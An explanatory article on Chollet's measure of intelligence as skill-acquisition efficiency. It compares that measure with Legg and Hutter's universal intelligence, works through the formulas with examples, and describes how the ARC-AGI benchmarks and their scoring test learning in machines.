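# Skill and skill-acquisition efficiency as measures of what a machine can do

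## What is the difference between having a skill and being able to acquire one?

In artificial intelligence (AI), a skill is a level of performance on a given task, such as how often a program wins at chess or how many photographs it sorts correctly. Researchers mostly judge machines by their skills, because skills are easy to score. Skill-acquisition efficiency is how much new skill a system gains for the prior knowledge and experience it uses. Prior knowledge ("priors") is the task-relevant information a system has before it encounters the task, and experience is the task-relevant information it receives while learning. If two programs play chess equally well, but one needed billions of positions to get there and the other needed a few hundred games, the second has the higher skill-acquisition efficiency.

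François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) argued that intelligence is the efficiency with which a system acquires skills, and that skill alone is a poor measure of it. Chollet gave a formula for this efficiency and published a set of puzzles meant to test it, the first of the benchmarks now known as ARC-AGI. *ARC-AGI Series*, by ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the benchmarks, likewise defines artificial general intelligence as a system that matches the learning efficiency of humans. It rejects the rival definition, which is based on the share of valuable work a system can automate.

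### Two conceptions of intelligence

Chollet traces the disagreement to two founders of the field. Marvin Minsky wrote in 1968 that AI is the science of getting machines to do things that would take intelligence if people did them. By that definition, a machine succeeds if it does the task well, however it came to do so. Many AI textbooks did not mention learning until the mid-1980s.

Chollet contrasts Minsky's view with a definition he credits to John McCarthy, as paraphrased by the computer scientist José Hernández-Orallo, in which AI makes machines do "tasks they have never seen and have not been prepared for beforehand". The credit is a little generous, because Hernández-Orallo (2014), in *AI Evaluation*, quotes McCarthy's own definition as "the science and engineering of making intelligent machines" and presents the wording about unseen tasks as going beyond it. McCarthy cared about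 generality, but he expected it to come from better stores of knowledge. The idea has been attributed to him since, and Chollet still credits him with it. In a later talk, summarised in The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling*, Chollet compared skill to travelling on an existing road network and intelligence to building roads to places that have none.

The two conceptions require different tests. Hernández-Orallo distinguishes task-oriented evaluation, which suits a system built for one job, from ability-oriented evaluation, which suits a system that must handle jobs nobody specified in advance. *Just aware enough* (2026), a paper on how to assess awareness in artificial systems, still draws on this distinction. The General Game Playing competition, which began in 2005, was an early move towards ability-oriented testing. It gives each program the rules of a game only when play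 starts. But the rules always come in the same formal language, which limits how unfamiliar the games can be, and Hernández-Orallo expected many of the good entrants to be helpless at Atari video games.

Psychologists made a similar distinction between human abilities in the 1940s. In 1943, Raymond Cattell divided adult mental capacity into fluid ability, a general power to perceive relations in old or new material, and crystallized ability, the habits of discrimination a person formed long ago in a particular field. *Hebb and Cattell* (Brown, 2016) uses the two men's letters to show that much of the idea came from the psychologist Donald Hebb. Hebb had tested patients after brain surgery in Montreal and found that standard intelligence tests often showed no loss. One 27-year-old man scored 83 before surgeons removed both his frontal lobes and 94 afterwards. Hebb came to think that a person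 may need much more intellectual power to arrive at a superior response for the first time than to keep giving it.

Chollet maps skill onto Cattell's crystallized ability, and the ability to acquire skill onto his fluid ability. Cattell also wrote that crystallized ability forms "through the operation of fluid ability". If he is right, a person's established skill is evidence of earlier learning. The same may not hold for a machine, because an engineer can build the skill in directly.

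### What skill at chess is evidence of

No one is born able to play chess or with a special predisposition for it. A person who plays well must have learned the game in part of one lifetime, using the same general abilities they use for reading or cooking. Chollet therefore thinks it is safe to infer general learning ability from a human player's strength. This inference depends on knowing that people start with no chess skill and have time to play relatively few games.

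Research on chess players offers qualified support for Chollet's inference. In *Does Far Transfer Exist?*, Sala and Gobet (2017) pooled earlier studies and found that chess players scored half a standard deviation above non-players on overall cognitive ability. Among players, stronger players tended to have higher fluid intelligence. The gap between players and non-players is moderate. If both groups' scores follow bell curves of equal width, a randomly chosen player would outscore a randomly chosen non-player about 64% of the time. But these findings compare people with one another, and Chollet's inference depends only on the learning ability that people in general share.

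The same authors also looked at whether learning chess improves anything else. Across all the studies of chess lessons for children, the average gain on other cognitive and academic measures was 0.34 standard deviations. The only study that gave its comparison group another activity found a gain of 0.10. Chess experts rely heavily on tens of thousands of remembered configurations of pieces, which are of little use away from the board. So even in people, chess skill is narrow, and it is evidence of a broader ability that was there before it.

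IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Engines of its type use background knowledge from human experts, who devised the features for scoring a position, such as king safety and pawn structure. The engines then search through millions of continuations. In 1973 the psychologist and computer scientist Allen Newell observed that chess involves planning, evaluation and several varieties of learning, and many researchers assumed that a machine would need all of these to play well. Chollet replies that general ability is sufficient for chess but not necessary. Hernández-Orallo goes further and credits Kasparov's defeat to Deep Blue's research team, helped by a powerful computer.

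Some people find this reply too convenient. The historian Pamela McCorduck described an "AI effect" in which critics said, each time somebody got a computer to do something clever, that it was not thinking. Chollet answers that the complaint confuses a process with its product. The engineers used intelligence to work out how to make a machine play chess, and the finished program records the result, much as paper records a proof. This answer seems right for Deep Blue, but it is harder to apply to a program that learns its own way of playing.

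DeepMind's AlphaZero is such a program. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, gave it the rules of each game and no other knowledge of play. It uses a neural network, a large mathematical function with many adjustable numbers. The function takes a board position and returns a probability for each possible move and an estimate of how the game will end. The numbers start out random. AlphaZero plays against itself, choosing moves by a search that the network guides. Training then adjusts the numbers to bring the estimates closer to the actual results, and the move probabilities closer to the probabilities produced by the search.

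AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a champion conventional chess engine, after four hours of training, but it needed an enormous amount of experience to do so. 5,000 specialised chips generated games for it to learn from, and in those four hours the network was adjusted 300,000 times using 4,096 examples each time, or about 1.2 billion examples counting any repeats. A person who looked at one position every second without sleeping would need 39 years to see as many.

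Silver and colleagues used the same AlphaZero algorithm for chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess), but trained a separate network for each game. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that a network trained for chess cannot play Go well. The training procedure can therefore acquire at least three skills, while each network it produces has one. Whether "AlphaZero" can learn a new game depends on whether the name refers to the training procedure or to a trained network.

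### How built-in knowledge and data buy skill

Chollet argues more generally that developers can "buy" skill for a system with unlimited priors or unlimited training data, and that a high score is then little evidence of how the system would perform on other tasks.

A small program that took IQ tests shows how programmers' prior knowledge can give a machine a skill. Hernández-Orallo recounts that Sanghi and Dowe wrote the program in 2003 in fewer than 1,000 lines of code, and that it averaged about 96 on a dozen tests, close to the human average. They had looked at the common kinds of question beforehand and written routines for several of them, and the program switched to whichever routine fitted. A person with the same score would have had to work out the patterns, but here the programmers had done so in advance. The psychologist Douglas Detterman later proposed a challenge that guarded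 against this. Programmers could see the types of test beforehand at the first level but not at the second, and he would call a machine truly intelligent only if it passed the second.

To show how data alone can produce skill, Chollet imagines a lookup table that stores situations from a video game, each with a good action attached. In a new situation, the program finds the most similar stored one and repeats its action. The program can handle slight novelty, and how much depends entirely on its rule for judging similarity. Adding entries makes a close match more likely but does not improve the rule, so with enough entries the program can reach any score without generalising any better.

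His real-world example is OpenAI Five, a system for the team video game Dota 2. It trained on the equivalent of 45,000 years of play and beat top human players in a version of the game limited to 16 of its more than 100 characters. Within days of OpenAI opening it to the public, players who were not champions found ways to beat it reliably.

The argument has limits, and Chollet acknowledges some of them. If all anyone wants is a chess engine, strength at chess is the right thing to measure. People also bring priors and long experience to most tasks, so what matters is how much of each a system used. The argument shows that skill obtained through priors or training data does not prove learning ability, but a system with vast training data may still have it. In 2019 Chollet judged, on the evidence then available, that deep-learning systems resembled the lookup table, but he allowed that later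 methods might generalise more strongly. Language models have since become the main test of that judgement.

### Language models, prompts and harnesses

A language model is also a neural network, but it works with text instead of board positions. Developers first pretrain it on a very large body of writing, which software splits into tokens (words or parts of words). Given a passage, the network assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training program then slightly adjusts the network's numbers to make the actual next token more probable. After an immense number of these adjustments, the network can continue many kinds of text, and to do that well it has to capture a good deal of grammar, fact and method. Developers then usually add post-training, which refines the model for specific tasks. According to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, an account of that year's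 International AI Safety Report, improvements in capability increasingly come from post-training.

The adjustable numbers are the model's weights. Once training ends, developers ordinarily freeze the weights, meaning they stay unchanged while people use the model. A question affects the model's output but doesn't change its weights, so the next conversation starts from the same numbers.

The prompt is the text that a user or a program gives the model. It can contain an instruction, a document, or few-shot examples, which are a handful of worked cases of the task. Someone who wants to sort film reviews might write out four reviews, label each "positive" or "negative", and add a fifth without a label. Models often do better with such examples. Researchers call this improvement in-context learning because it comes from the prompt while the weights stay frozen.

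Whether in-context learning should be called "learning" is a separate question. Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, distinguish two ways a model might use examples. In task recognition, the model uses them to identify a task it can already do. The examples must show what the inputs and labels look like, but not which label belongs to which input. In task learning, the model infers a new rule connecting inputs to labels from the pairs, so the correct pairing matters. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, use the same two terms in nearly the same sense.

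A model usually runs inside software, called a harness, that feeds it inputs, stores its notes or reasoning, and carries out its actions. In a computer game, for instance, a harness might turn each screen into text, pass that to the model with a record of earlier moves, and convert the reply into a key press. The harness can therefore carry experience from one step to the next even though the model's weights don't change. It can also contain the developers' knowledge of the task, which counts as a prior.

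This makes a frozen language model a harder case than AlphaZero's chess network. Examples in a prompt can change how well the model does a task, and this may be because it learns from them or because they bring out an ability it already had. *Just aware enough* cites a definition by Harding and Sharadin, by which a model has a capability if, under appropriate conditions, it would reliably succeed when it "tries". By that standard, a model may have had a skill long before anyone found the prompt that showed it. This leaves open whether a model with frozen weights can acquire a skill or only show one it already has, and whether it can produce anything new or only rearrange what its training put in.

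## How is skill-acquisition efficiency defined and calculated?

Chollet turns skill-acquisition efficiency into a formula by separating the learner from what it produces and expressing priors, experience and the difficulty of generalizing as lengths of computer programs.

### The system, the task and the skill program

A task produces situations and scores the responses to them. In chess, a board position is a situation and a move is a response. The intelligent system generates a skill program, which responds to the situations. In Chollet's example, a training algorithm for games is the intelligent system, and the finished network that plays one game is the skill program. Skill is therefore a property of the program, and intelligence of the system that generated it.

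Training runs in rounds. In each round, the task produces a situation, and the system generates a skill program without access to that situation. The program responds to the situation, the task returns a score and some feedback, and the system updates its internal state. When training ends, the system generates one last skill program. In the evaluation phase, that program responds to a new series of situations without further help from the system. Its skill is the average total score it would earn over infinitely many repetitions of the evaluation.

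In the formula, a curriculum is the whole sequence of situations, responses and feedback in one training run. The threshold of sufficient skill, $\theta_T$, is the score at which an evaluator counts task $T$ as solved. The scope is the set of tasks the evaluator averages over, and each task has a value, $\omega_T$, that reflects how much it matters. Chollet acknowledges that the thresholds and values are subjective.

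### Program length as a measure of information

The remaining quantities come from algorithmic information theory, which measures the information in a string $s$ by its algorithmic complexity, $H(s)$, the length of the shortest program that prints it. A million zeros have low complexity because a short program can print them in a loop, while a million random digits have high complexity because no program much shorter than the digits will reproduce them. The relative complexity $H(s_1|s_2)$ is the length of the shortest program that produces $s_1$ given $s_2$ as input. Programs are strings too, so relative complexity can measure how much of one program another already contains.

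Let $Sol_T^{\theta}$ be the shortest skill program that reaches the threshold in the evaluation. Priors are the share of this solution that the system's starting state, $IS_{t=0}$, already supplies:

$$P^{\theta}_{IS,T} = 1 - \frac{H(Sol^{\theta}_T|IS_{t=0})}{H(Sol^{\theta}_T)}$$

If the solution is 1,000 bits long and a 200-bit program can construct it from the system as it stands before training, the system's priors are 0.8. Irrelevant knowledge adds little to this value, so storing a botany textbook would barely change a system's priors for chess.

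Experience is the relevant information that is still new to the system at each step of training, added up over the curriculum $C$ and divided by the complexity of the solution:

$$E_{IS,T,C}^{\theta} = \frac{1}{H(Sol_T^{\theta})} \sum_t \left[ H(Sol_T^{\theta}|IS_t) - H(Sol_T^{\theta}|IS_t, data_t) \right]$$

Here $IS_t$ is the system at step $t$, and $data_t$ is the situation, response and feedback of that step. The sum counts what the system could have learned from each step, whether or not it did. Suppose a lesson containing a tenth of the solution is shown ten times. A system that absorbs the lesson the first time has experience of 0.1, because the repetitions add nothing. A system that absorbs nothing until the tenth time has experience of 1.0. A slow learner's experience can therefore exceed 1, which is the maximum for priors.

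Generalization difficulty is how far the solution goes beyond what the training examples determine. Let $TrainSol_{T,C}^{opt}$ be the shortest program that responds as well as possible to the training situations. The generalization difficulty is the share of the solution that is still missing once this program is available. The version in the final formula, which Chollet calls developer-aware, makes the starting system available as well, including whatever its developers built into it:

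$$GD^{\theta}_{IS,T,C} = \frac{H(Sol^{\theta}_T|TrainSol^{opt}_{T,C},IS_{t=0})}{H(Sol^{\theta}_T)}$$

Chollet describes developer-aware generalization difficulty as the share of the solution that the training program and starting system explain, but his formula gives the share they leave unexplained. His discussion matches the formula.

Chollet illustrates the idea with labeled points on a line. In the training data, the point at −0.75 is "false" and the point at 0.15 is "true". One of the shortest rules that fits both is "true if greater than zero", but it fails on the next point, −0.1, which is "true". A program that stores the earlier points and copies the label of the nearest one gets it right, but is longer. Chollet argues that preparing for an uncertain future requires a longer program. If the shortest program that fits the training data also passes the evaluation, the generalization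 difficulty is zero.

### The formula and a worked case

With these definitions, the intelligence of a system over a scope is:

$$I^{\theta_T}_{IS,scope} = \operatorname*{Avg}_{T \in scope} \left[ \omega_T \cdot \theta_T \sum_{C \in Cur^{\theta_T}_T} \left[ P_C \cdot \frac{GD^{\theta_T}_{IS,T,C}}{P^{\theta_T}_{IS,T} + E^{\theta_T}_{IS,T,C}} \right] \right]$$

The fraction divides the generalization difficulty by the total relevant information the system had from priors and experience. $P_C$ is the probability of a particular curriculum, a different quantity from the priors, which also use the letter $P$. The sum covers only the curricula that bring the system up to the threshold, $Cur_{T}^{\theta_{T}}$, so a system that succeeds half the time gets no credit for its failures. The evaluator multiplies the sum by the threshold and the value of the task, then averages over all tasks in the scope.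 Another version of the formula replaces the threshold with the highest skill the system can reach on each task.

The efficiency score has no upper limit, so a score of 1.2 does not mean 120% of a maximum. Chollet points out that scores can be compared only when they cover the same scope of tasks. Otherwise, a system that could learn a single task very efficiently would score higher than one that learned a thousand tasks slightly less efficiently.

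Suppose two systems reach the same skill on one task, and each is certain to follow a single successful curriculum. If the value and the threshold are set to 1, the score is generalization difficulty divided by the sum of priors and experience. System A has priors of 0.8 and needs experience of 0.1, while System B has priors of 0.2 and needs experience of 0.3. If the generalization difficulty is 0.6 for both, A scores 0.6/0.9 = 0.67 and B scores 0.6/0.5 = 1.2. B scores higher because its priors and experience have a smaller sum, although a test of skill would rate the two systems equally.

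However, A's score is impossible under the definitions. A's starting state already supplies 0.8 of the solution, so at most 0.2 can be missing. Its developer-aware generalization difficulty therefore cannot be 0.6, and its score is at most 0.2/0.9, or 0.22. B's score is possible. Its priors and experience cover half of the shortest solution, but B may pass with a different, longer program, so its difficulty could be as high as 0.8.

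With the correction, B's score is more than five times A's. Priors lower a score in two ways, by increasing the denominator and limiting the numerator. A system that starts with the complete solution scores zero, however well it performs.

### Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, had already used the same branch of mathematics to build a different measure. They define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. The agent takes actions, and the environment returns observations and rewards. Their formula is:

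$$\Upsilon(\pi) := \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

$V_{\mu}^{\pi}$ is the expected total reward of agent $\pi$ in environment $\mu$. $E$ contains every environment that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. $K(\mu)$ is the environment's algorithmic complexity, which Chollet writes as $H$. Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight, so simple environments count the most.

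The weighting follows Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging performance across many environments but rejects the use of Occam's razor. The measure is still influential. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses it as a notional scale for placing human-level AI, superintelligence and AIXI, a theoretical agent that achieves the highest possible score but that no computer could run.

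Deep Blue scores low on both measures. Legg and Hutter rank it below a very simple agent that keeps a table of which actions earned rewards, because Deep Blue can exploit only one fairly complex environment. On Chollet's measure, Deep Blue earns little credit even for chess, because its programmers supplied most of the solution.

The two measures treat prior knowledge differently. $\Upsilon$ counts reward from the first round, so an agent scores higher if it learns quickly, but also if it already knows the answer. Suppose the right action in round $k$ gives a reward of $2^{-k}$, as in one of Legg and Hutter's examples. An agent that already knows the right action gets a total of 1, while one that needs three rounds to discover it gets 1/8. System A, with its large head start, could therefore easily outrank System B on $\Upsilon$, though B is far ahead on Chollet's measure.

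The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that passes for intelligent by looking up every reply in an enormous table. Legg and Hutter accept that such a machine would count as highly intelligent if it succeeded across a wide range of environments, however inefficient its method. On Chollet's measure, it would score close to zero because its stored answers are priors.

Chollet also disagrees with Legg and Hutter about Occam's razor. Most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a longer formula fits the same numbers and gives 58. Legg and Hutter treat the preference for 10 as a sign of intelligence. On Chollet's definitions, the shortest program that fits the first four numbers also gives the fifth, so the generalization difficulty is zero and the task adds nothing to the score. Chollet concludes that a system that only finds the simplest program consistent with its data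 can do well only on tasks of zero difficulty. This seems too harsh, because he defines generalization difficulty as if that program were already available. Finding it can be very hard, and no algorithm can do it in every case.

In *What the F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, Bennett (2025) objects that both Chollet's measure and $\Upsilon$ equate simplicity with generality. The objection applies better to $\Upsilon$, because although Chollet uses the shortest solution as a reference point, his generalization difficulty is above zero only when the simplest fit to past data is not good enough.

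### Where a language model begins and ends

Applying Chollet's formula requires deciding what the system is and when its learning starts. This problem already arose with AlphaZero. For a language model, there are at least three places to draw the boundary.

One option is to treat the training procedure and the untrained network together as the system being measured. The training text is then its experience, and its priors are little more than the design of the network and the learning algorithm. This option is the closest match to Chollet's example of a training algorithm for games. The frozen model is then a skill program, which by definition cannot acquire skills. It may still adapt to its prompt, since Chollet allows a skill program to have a working memory and to handle new situations within its task.

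The boundary can instead go around the trained weights. Everything the model gained from pretraining then counts as priors, and the examples in the prompt are the experience. The skill program is the model together with those examples. This suits a language model but would not suit a chess network, because a language model uses the same weights for many tasks and the prompt specifies which one to do.

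If a model's trained weights count as priors, its score depends on the task. A model trained on many film reviews starts with nearly the whole solution to sorting them, so its priors are near 1, its generalization difficulty is near 0, and it scores almost nothing even if it sorts them well. If the model must instead learn a newly invented rule from the prompt, its weights supply much less of the solution, and it could score high by succeeding after a few examples.

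Pretraining counts as prior knowledge if the system being scored is the trained model, and as experience if it is the untrained network. This choice can change the score a great deal. Suppose a model learns a made-up word-order rule from its prompt and, to use invented numbers, the weights supply 0.3 of the solution, the prompt supplies another 0.3, and the generalization difficulty is 0.6. If the system is the trained model, the score is 0.6/0.6, or 1.0. If it is the untrained network, whose small priors we can ignore, the curriculum runs from the first training text to the end of the prompt. If the network met its 0.3 of relevant information twenty times before absorbing it, that part of its experience comes to 6, and the prompt adds 0.3. The score is then 0.6/6.3, or about 0.1, even though the model and its answers are the same.

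Chollet separates knowledge about the world from innate strategies for learning, and says that only the knowledge should count against a system as a prior, because the strategies are the intelligence being tested. He concedes that the line is partly subjective, since knowledge helps people learn. The line is especially hard to draw for a language model, because pretraining may give it both facts and ways of picking up patterns from examples. The formula makes no such distinction and counts any information in the starting state that shortens the route to the solution as a prior.

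Comparisons between machines and people need the same care. Chollet treats what people are born with as priors and what they learn during their lives as experience, so an untrained network corresponds to a newborn. Someone who compares an adult with a trained model after giving each five examples is instead counting the adult's schooling and the model's pretraining as priors, which is reasonable as long as both are treated the same way.

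The widest boundary of the system includes the harness and the developers. Suppose the developers watch a model fail at a computer game, work out one of the game's rules and write it into the harness. The model then plays better with the same weights. If the system is only the model and its harness, the developers have replaced it with a new system that has larger priors. If the system also includes the developers, watching the failures was experience and rewriting the harness was learning. That larger system has acquired a skill, perhaps very efficiently, but the people did much of the learning, as they did for the small program that took IQ tests.

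### Objections to the definition

Nobody can calculate the score of a real system, because no algorithm can compute the complexity $H$ of every string. $\Upsilon$ has the same problem. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, describe it as "only asymptotically computable" and try to approximate it. Gurevich (2024), in *On a measure of intelligence*, gives a proof that no computable function stays within a fixed distance of $H$.

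Gurevich also shows that the choice of programming language can greatly change the result. Complexities in two general-purpose languages differ by at most a constant, the length of a translator between them. Mathematicians can often ignore that constant, but it matters in a ratio. Suppose the top of the generalization-difficulty fraction is 1 bit and the bottom is 100 bits, so the difficulty is 0.01. In a language where every complexity is a million bits greater, the fraction becomes 1,000,001/1,000,100, or almost 1. If System A's solution were 100 bits long, the same change would shrink its priors from 0.8 to less than 0.0001.

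The student replies that an evaluator could fix one language with as little built-in information as possible, and Gurevich accepts this in principle. Legg and Hutter likewise expect the constant to be small for reasonable choices of language. A small constant helps most when solutions are long. The solution to a small puzzle may not be much longer than the constant, in which case the puzzle's difficulty depends heavily on the language. Gurevich concludes that the mathematics can inspire Chollet's approach but is not really its foundation.

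Researchers have looked for workable substitutes. The C-Test, which Hernández-Orallo developed before either measure appeared, grades letter sequences by difficulty, using a version of complexity that also counts a program's running time. *Towards A Measure Of General Machine Intelligence* (2021) proposes a "g-index" that rises with performance and generalization difficulty and falls with the number of training examples. The ARC benchmarks try to hold priors and experience roughly constant instead of calculating the formula.

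So nobody can claim to have measured a system's efficiency with the formula itself. But simple comparisons are still possible. If two systems are equally skilled and have similar priors, we can see which one needed less experience without computing $H$.

Another complaint is that the formula leaves out how much computing a system uses. A system that tests a billion candidate solutions can get the same score as one that tests ten, if both used the same information. Chollet acknowledges this and lists computing, time, energy and risk as factors that others could add. He left them out because he thought information efficiency was the most useful focus for research in 2019.

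Legg and Hutter exclude the amount of computing a system uses on principle, and call resource limits in a definition of intelligence "superfluous, or wrong". They argue that nobody would call a rat with human-level abilities more intelligent than a human just because its brain was smaller. The AI researcher Pei Wang does include resource limits. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) quotes his definition of intelligence as the capacity to adapt "while operating with insufficient knowledge and resources". Bennett prefers Wang's approach and argues for a measure that covers both how fast a system adapts and how much energy it needs. The g-index also falls as a system uses more computing.

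Leaving computing out of the measure matters most when a system can make up for scarce examples with a huge search. Evaluators can report how much computing the system used next to its score, which is easier than deciding how much computing is worth one bit of experience.

Chollet says that people are far more specialized than they seem. For instance, they are good at finding the shortest route through a small set of points, but at finding the longest route they do worse than one of the simplest rules of thumb. He concludes that any measure of intelligence needs a chosen scope, and that human tasks are the only scope researchers can meaningfully assess at present. He therefore rejects Legg and Hutter's attempt to put all intelligence on one absolute scale.

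Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) criticise both positions in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*. They say that calling a human-centred scope "general" is a contradiction in terms, and that nothing with finite resources can perform strongly in every computable environment. They illustrate human limits with Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the greatest chess player of all time, who is much weaker than the best chess programs. They report that Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk replied that brains are general because they could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real brains have limited memory, time and attention, so they can handle only a tiny share of possible problems.

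Goldfeder and colleagues also cite the "No Free Lunch" theorem, under which no learning method is best for every problem. That argument is weaker, because the theorem assumes that all problems count equally, and Legg and Hutter had already pointed out that $\Upsilon$ gives simple environments more weight. Goldfeder and colleagues also favour measuring how fast a system adapts to new tasks, so they disagree with Chollet mostly about the word "general". The choice of scope still matters in practice, because we can learn little from a score over human tasks about a system whose strengths lie elsewhere.

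Intelligence may be more than efficiency. One system might learn quickly but never get beyond school mathematics, while another learns slowly but eventually proves deep theorems. If the threshold is set at school level, the quick learner scores higher. The version of the formula that uses each system's highest skill gives the slow learner some credit, but Chollet warns that comparing efficiency means little when two systems reach very different levels of skill.

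*Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (2025) follows Chollet in separating skill from intelligence. It counts only the ability to generate skills as intelligence, but adds that this ability can itself be considered a "meta-skill". Chollet similarly says that no single task can demonstrate intelligence unless the task is to acquire skills across a broad range.

Gurevich accepts that efficient learning is a manifestation of intelligence but doubts that all of intelligence, a broad notion, can be reduced to it. He discussed this with the computer scientist Leslie Valiant, who asked what real-world phenomenon Chollet's model corresponds to. Chollet had said in 2019 that he meant his definition to be useful for research and for designing tests, not to be the one true definition of intelligence. If usefulness is the standard, the definition has to be judged largely by the tests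 that came from it.

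## How do the ARC benchmarks test learning, and what have the scores shown?

Chollet's 2019 puzzles, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, are now called ARC-AGI-1. He designed them to hold priors and experience nearly constant. The puzzles require only knowledge that almost everyone has, and every test-taker sees the same few examples. If that control works, a higher score means that a system acquired more skill from the same information.

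### Grid puzzles with a few demonstrations

Each puzzle begins with a few demonstrations, usually about three. Each is a pair of grids of coloured squares, an input and an output, and a single unstated rule turns every input into its output. The test-taker then gets a new input grid and must produce its output, getting the dimensions and every square right. Suppose each input shows several scattered shapes, and each output shows only the largest, coloured grey. A person soon guesses the rule and can apply it to a grid with different shapes in different places.

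The rules differ from puzzle to puzzle, so the answer to one helps little with the next. In Chollet's formula, the demonstrations are the curriculum, and a program that applies the rule is the skill program.

The permitted priors come from the psychologist Elizabeth Spelke's theory of core knowledge, which describes what infants understand from birth or soon after. Chollet lists four. The first is that objects hold together, persist and affect each other on contact, and the second is that some things pursue goals. The third is the ability to count and compare small quantities, and the fourth is a grasp of simple geometry, such as symmetry and the difference between inside and outside. The puzzles require no language or facts about the world.

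ARC controls for practice more tightly in people than in machines. People come to the puzzles with core knowledge and little practice at coloured grids, but a developer can train a machine on any number of similar puzzles. Chollet's main safeguard was to publish only 800 of the original 1,000 puzzles and keep the other 200 as a hidden test set. In Kaggle contests, entrants submit programs that run on hidden puzzles without internet access. Commercial models run on their owners' computers, so ARC Prize tests them on a separate "semi-private" set, which the companies could in principle record.

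Hidden test sets stop anyone from memorising the answers, but developers know the kind of puzzle in advance, so the benchmark reaches only the first level of Detterman's challenge.

The human baseline depends on whether it describes the average person or people collectively. In *H-ARC*, LeGris and colleagues (2024) tested 1,729 people on puzzles from the public set of 800. On average, they solved 76% of the training puzzles they tried and 64% of the harder evaluation puzzles. For 790 of the 800 puzzles, at least one person found the solution.

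ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, has new puzzles in the same format as the original. Entries to the first Kaggle contest in 2020 had together solved 49% of the original's hidden puzzles using brute-force search, so about half the test could be solved by a method that nobody considered intelligent. The new puzzles often combine several rules, use a rule whose effect depends on the context, or contain symbols whose meaning the test-taker must work out. ARC Prize tested candidate puzzles on more than 400 people and kept only those that at least two people had solved within two attempts. The average participant solved about 60%. A machine that scores 70% therefore does better than the average participant but still fails puzzles that at least two people solved.

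### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with 135 small turn-based games. A player sees a grid and a few possible actions, and nobody explains what the actions do or how to win. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, a player must explore, build a model of how the game works, infer the goal and carry out a plan. The scored games are again hidden. ARC Prize (2026) argues that this makes them impossible to memorise.

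The main change is that a game gives information only when the player acts, whereas a puzzle gives everyone the same demonstrations. The number of actions is therefore a rough measure of how much experience a player used, which is one of the quantities in the denominator of Chollet's formula.

The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* sets out the scoring at launch. For each level that the machine completes, its score is:

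$$\text{level score} = \min\left[1, \left(\frac{\text{human actions}}{\text{machine actions}}\right)^2\right]$$

If the human baseline is 10 actions and the machine takes 100, the score is (10/100)², or 1%. Without the square it would be 10%. A machine that takes 20 actions scores 25%, and one that takes 5 scores 100%, because beating the human earns no bonus. Later levels of a game count for more than early ones. The designers also planned to limit machines to five times the human count to save money. If that limit applies to actions, a machine in this example would have to stop after 50, so the lowest score for finishing would be 4%, and a machine that needed 100 would score zero.

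In a Hacker News thread copied by qiksolve, Chollet explained that the formula discounts brute force and rewards progress beyond the tutorial levels. He adapted it from a standard measure of how directly a robot reaches its destination. He also said ARC Prize had tested about 500 people in 90-minute sessions.

The launch baseline was the second-best of ten first-time players, a demanding standard. In September 2026, ARC Prize instead compared a model's actions with those of the median tested human. The score squares the ratio of human to machine actions, which magnifies the effect of this choice. If the second-best player needs 10 actions and the median player 15, a machine that needs 30 scores 11% against the second-best player and 25% against the median player.

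The scores reflect both how many levels a machine finishes and how few actions it takes, so they shouldn't be read as the share of games won. A machine that finished every level with 26% more actions than the baseline would score about 63%, as would one that matched the baseline on levels worth 63% of the total and failed all the others. Like Chollet's definition, the score also leaves out computation, so a machine can reason for as long as it likes between actions without lowering its score.

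### From program search to test-time training

Johan Sonder Wind won the 2020 contest, under the name icecuber, with a program that solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles. He wrote 142 small operations on grids, such as cropping or reflecting them. The program tried combinations of these until it found some that reproduced the demonstrations, then applied those to the test input. The operations count as priors on Chollet's measure, and the program learned nothing from one puzzle that it could use on the next.

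Language models did worse for years. OpenAI's GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020, and its GPT-4o, a much larger effort, scored 5% in 2024. These models had frozen weights, had to infer each rule from the demonstrations in the prompt, and had not been trained to reason at length before answering.

Test-time training, which updates a model's weights on the examples in the task it is attempting, ended a stall in ARC scores. Jack Cole's team, MindsAI, had used it on ARC since 2023. Akyürek and colleagues studied it systematically in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Abstract Reasoning* (2024), using a language model with 8 billion weights. They first trained the model on many ARC-like puzzles. Then, for each test puzzle, they built a small training set from its demonstrations. With three demonstrations, they could hide the output of each in turn and train the model to predict it, using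 the other two as examples. Rotating and reflecting the grids in all eight possible ways turns those three exercises into 24, and swapping colours or reordering the demonstrations adds more.

To save computation, the researchers trained a small set of extra weights for each puzzle and left the original weights unchanged. The model then answered several rotated or reflected versions of the test question. The researchers converted the answers back to the original orientation and took a vote among them. They discarded the extra weights before the next puzzle.

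With test-time training, a model solved 53% of the public evaluation puzzles, and its accuracy was as much as six times higher than without it. Combined with a system that writes programs, it reached 61.9%, close to the human average in *H-ARC*. A team called the ARChitects used a similar method to win the 2024 Kaggle contest with 53.5% on hidden puzzles. MindsAI scored 55.5% but could not win because it did not publish its code.

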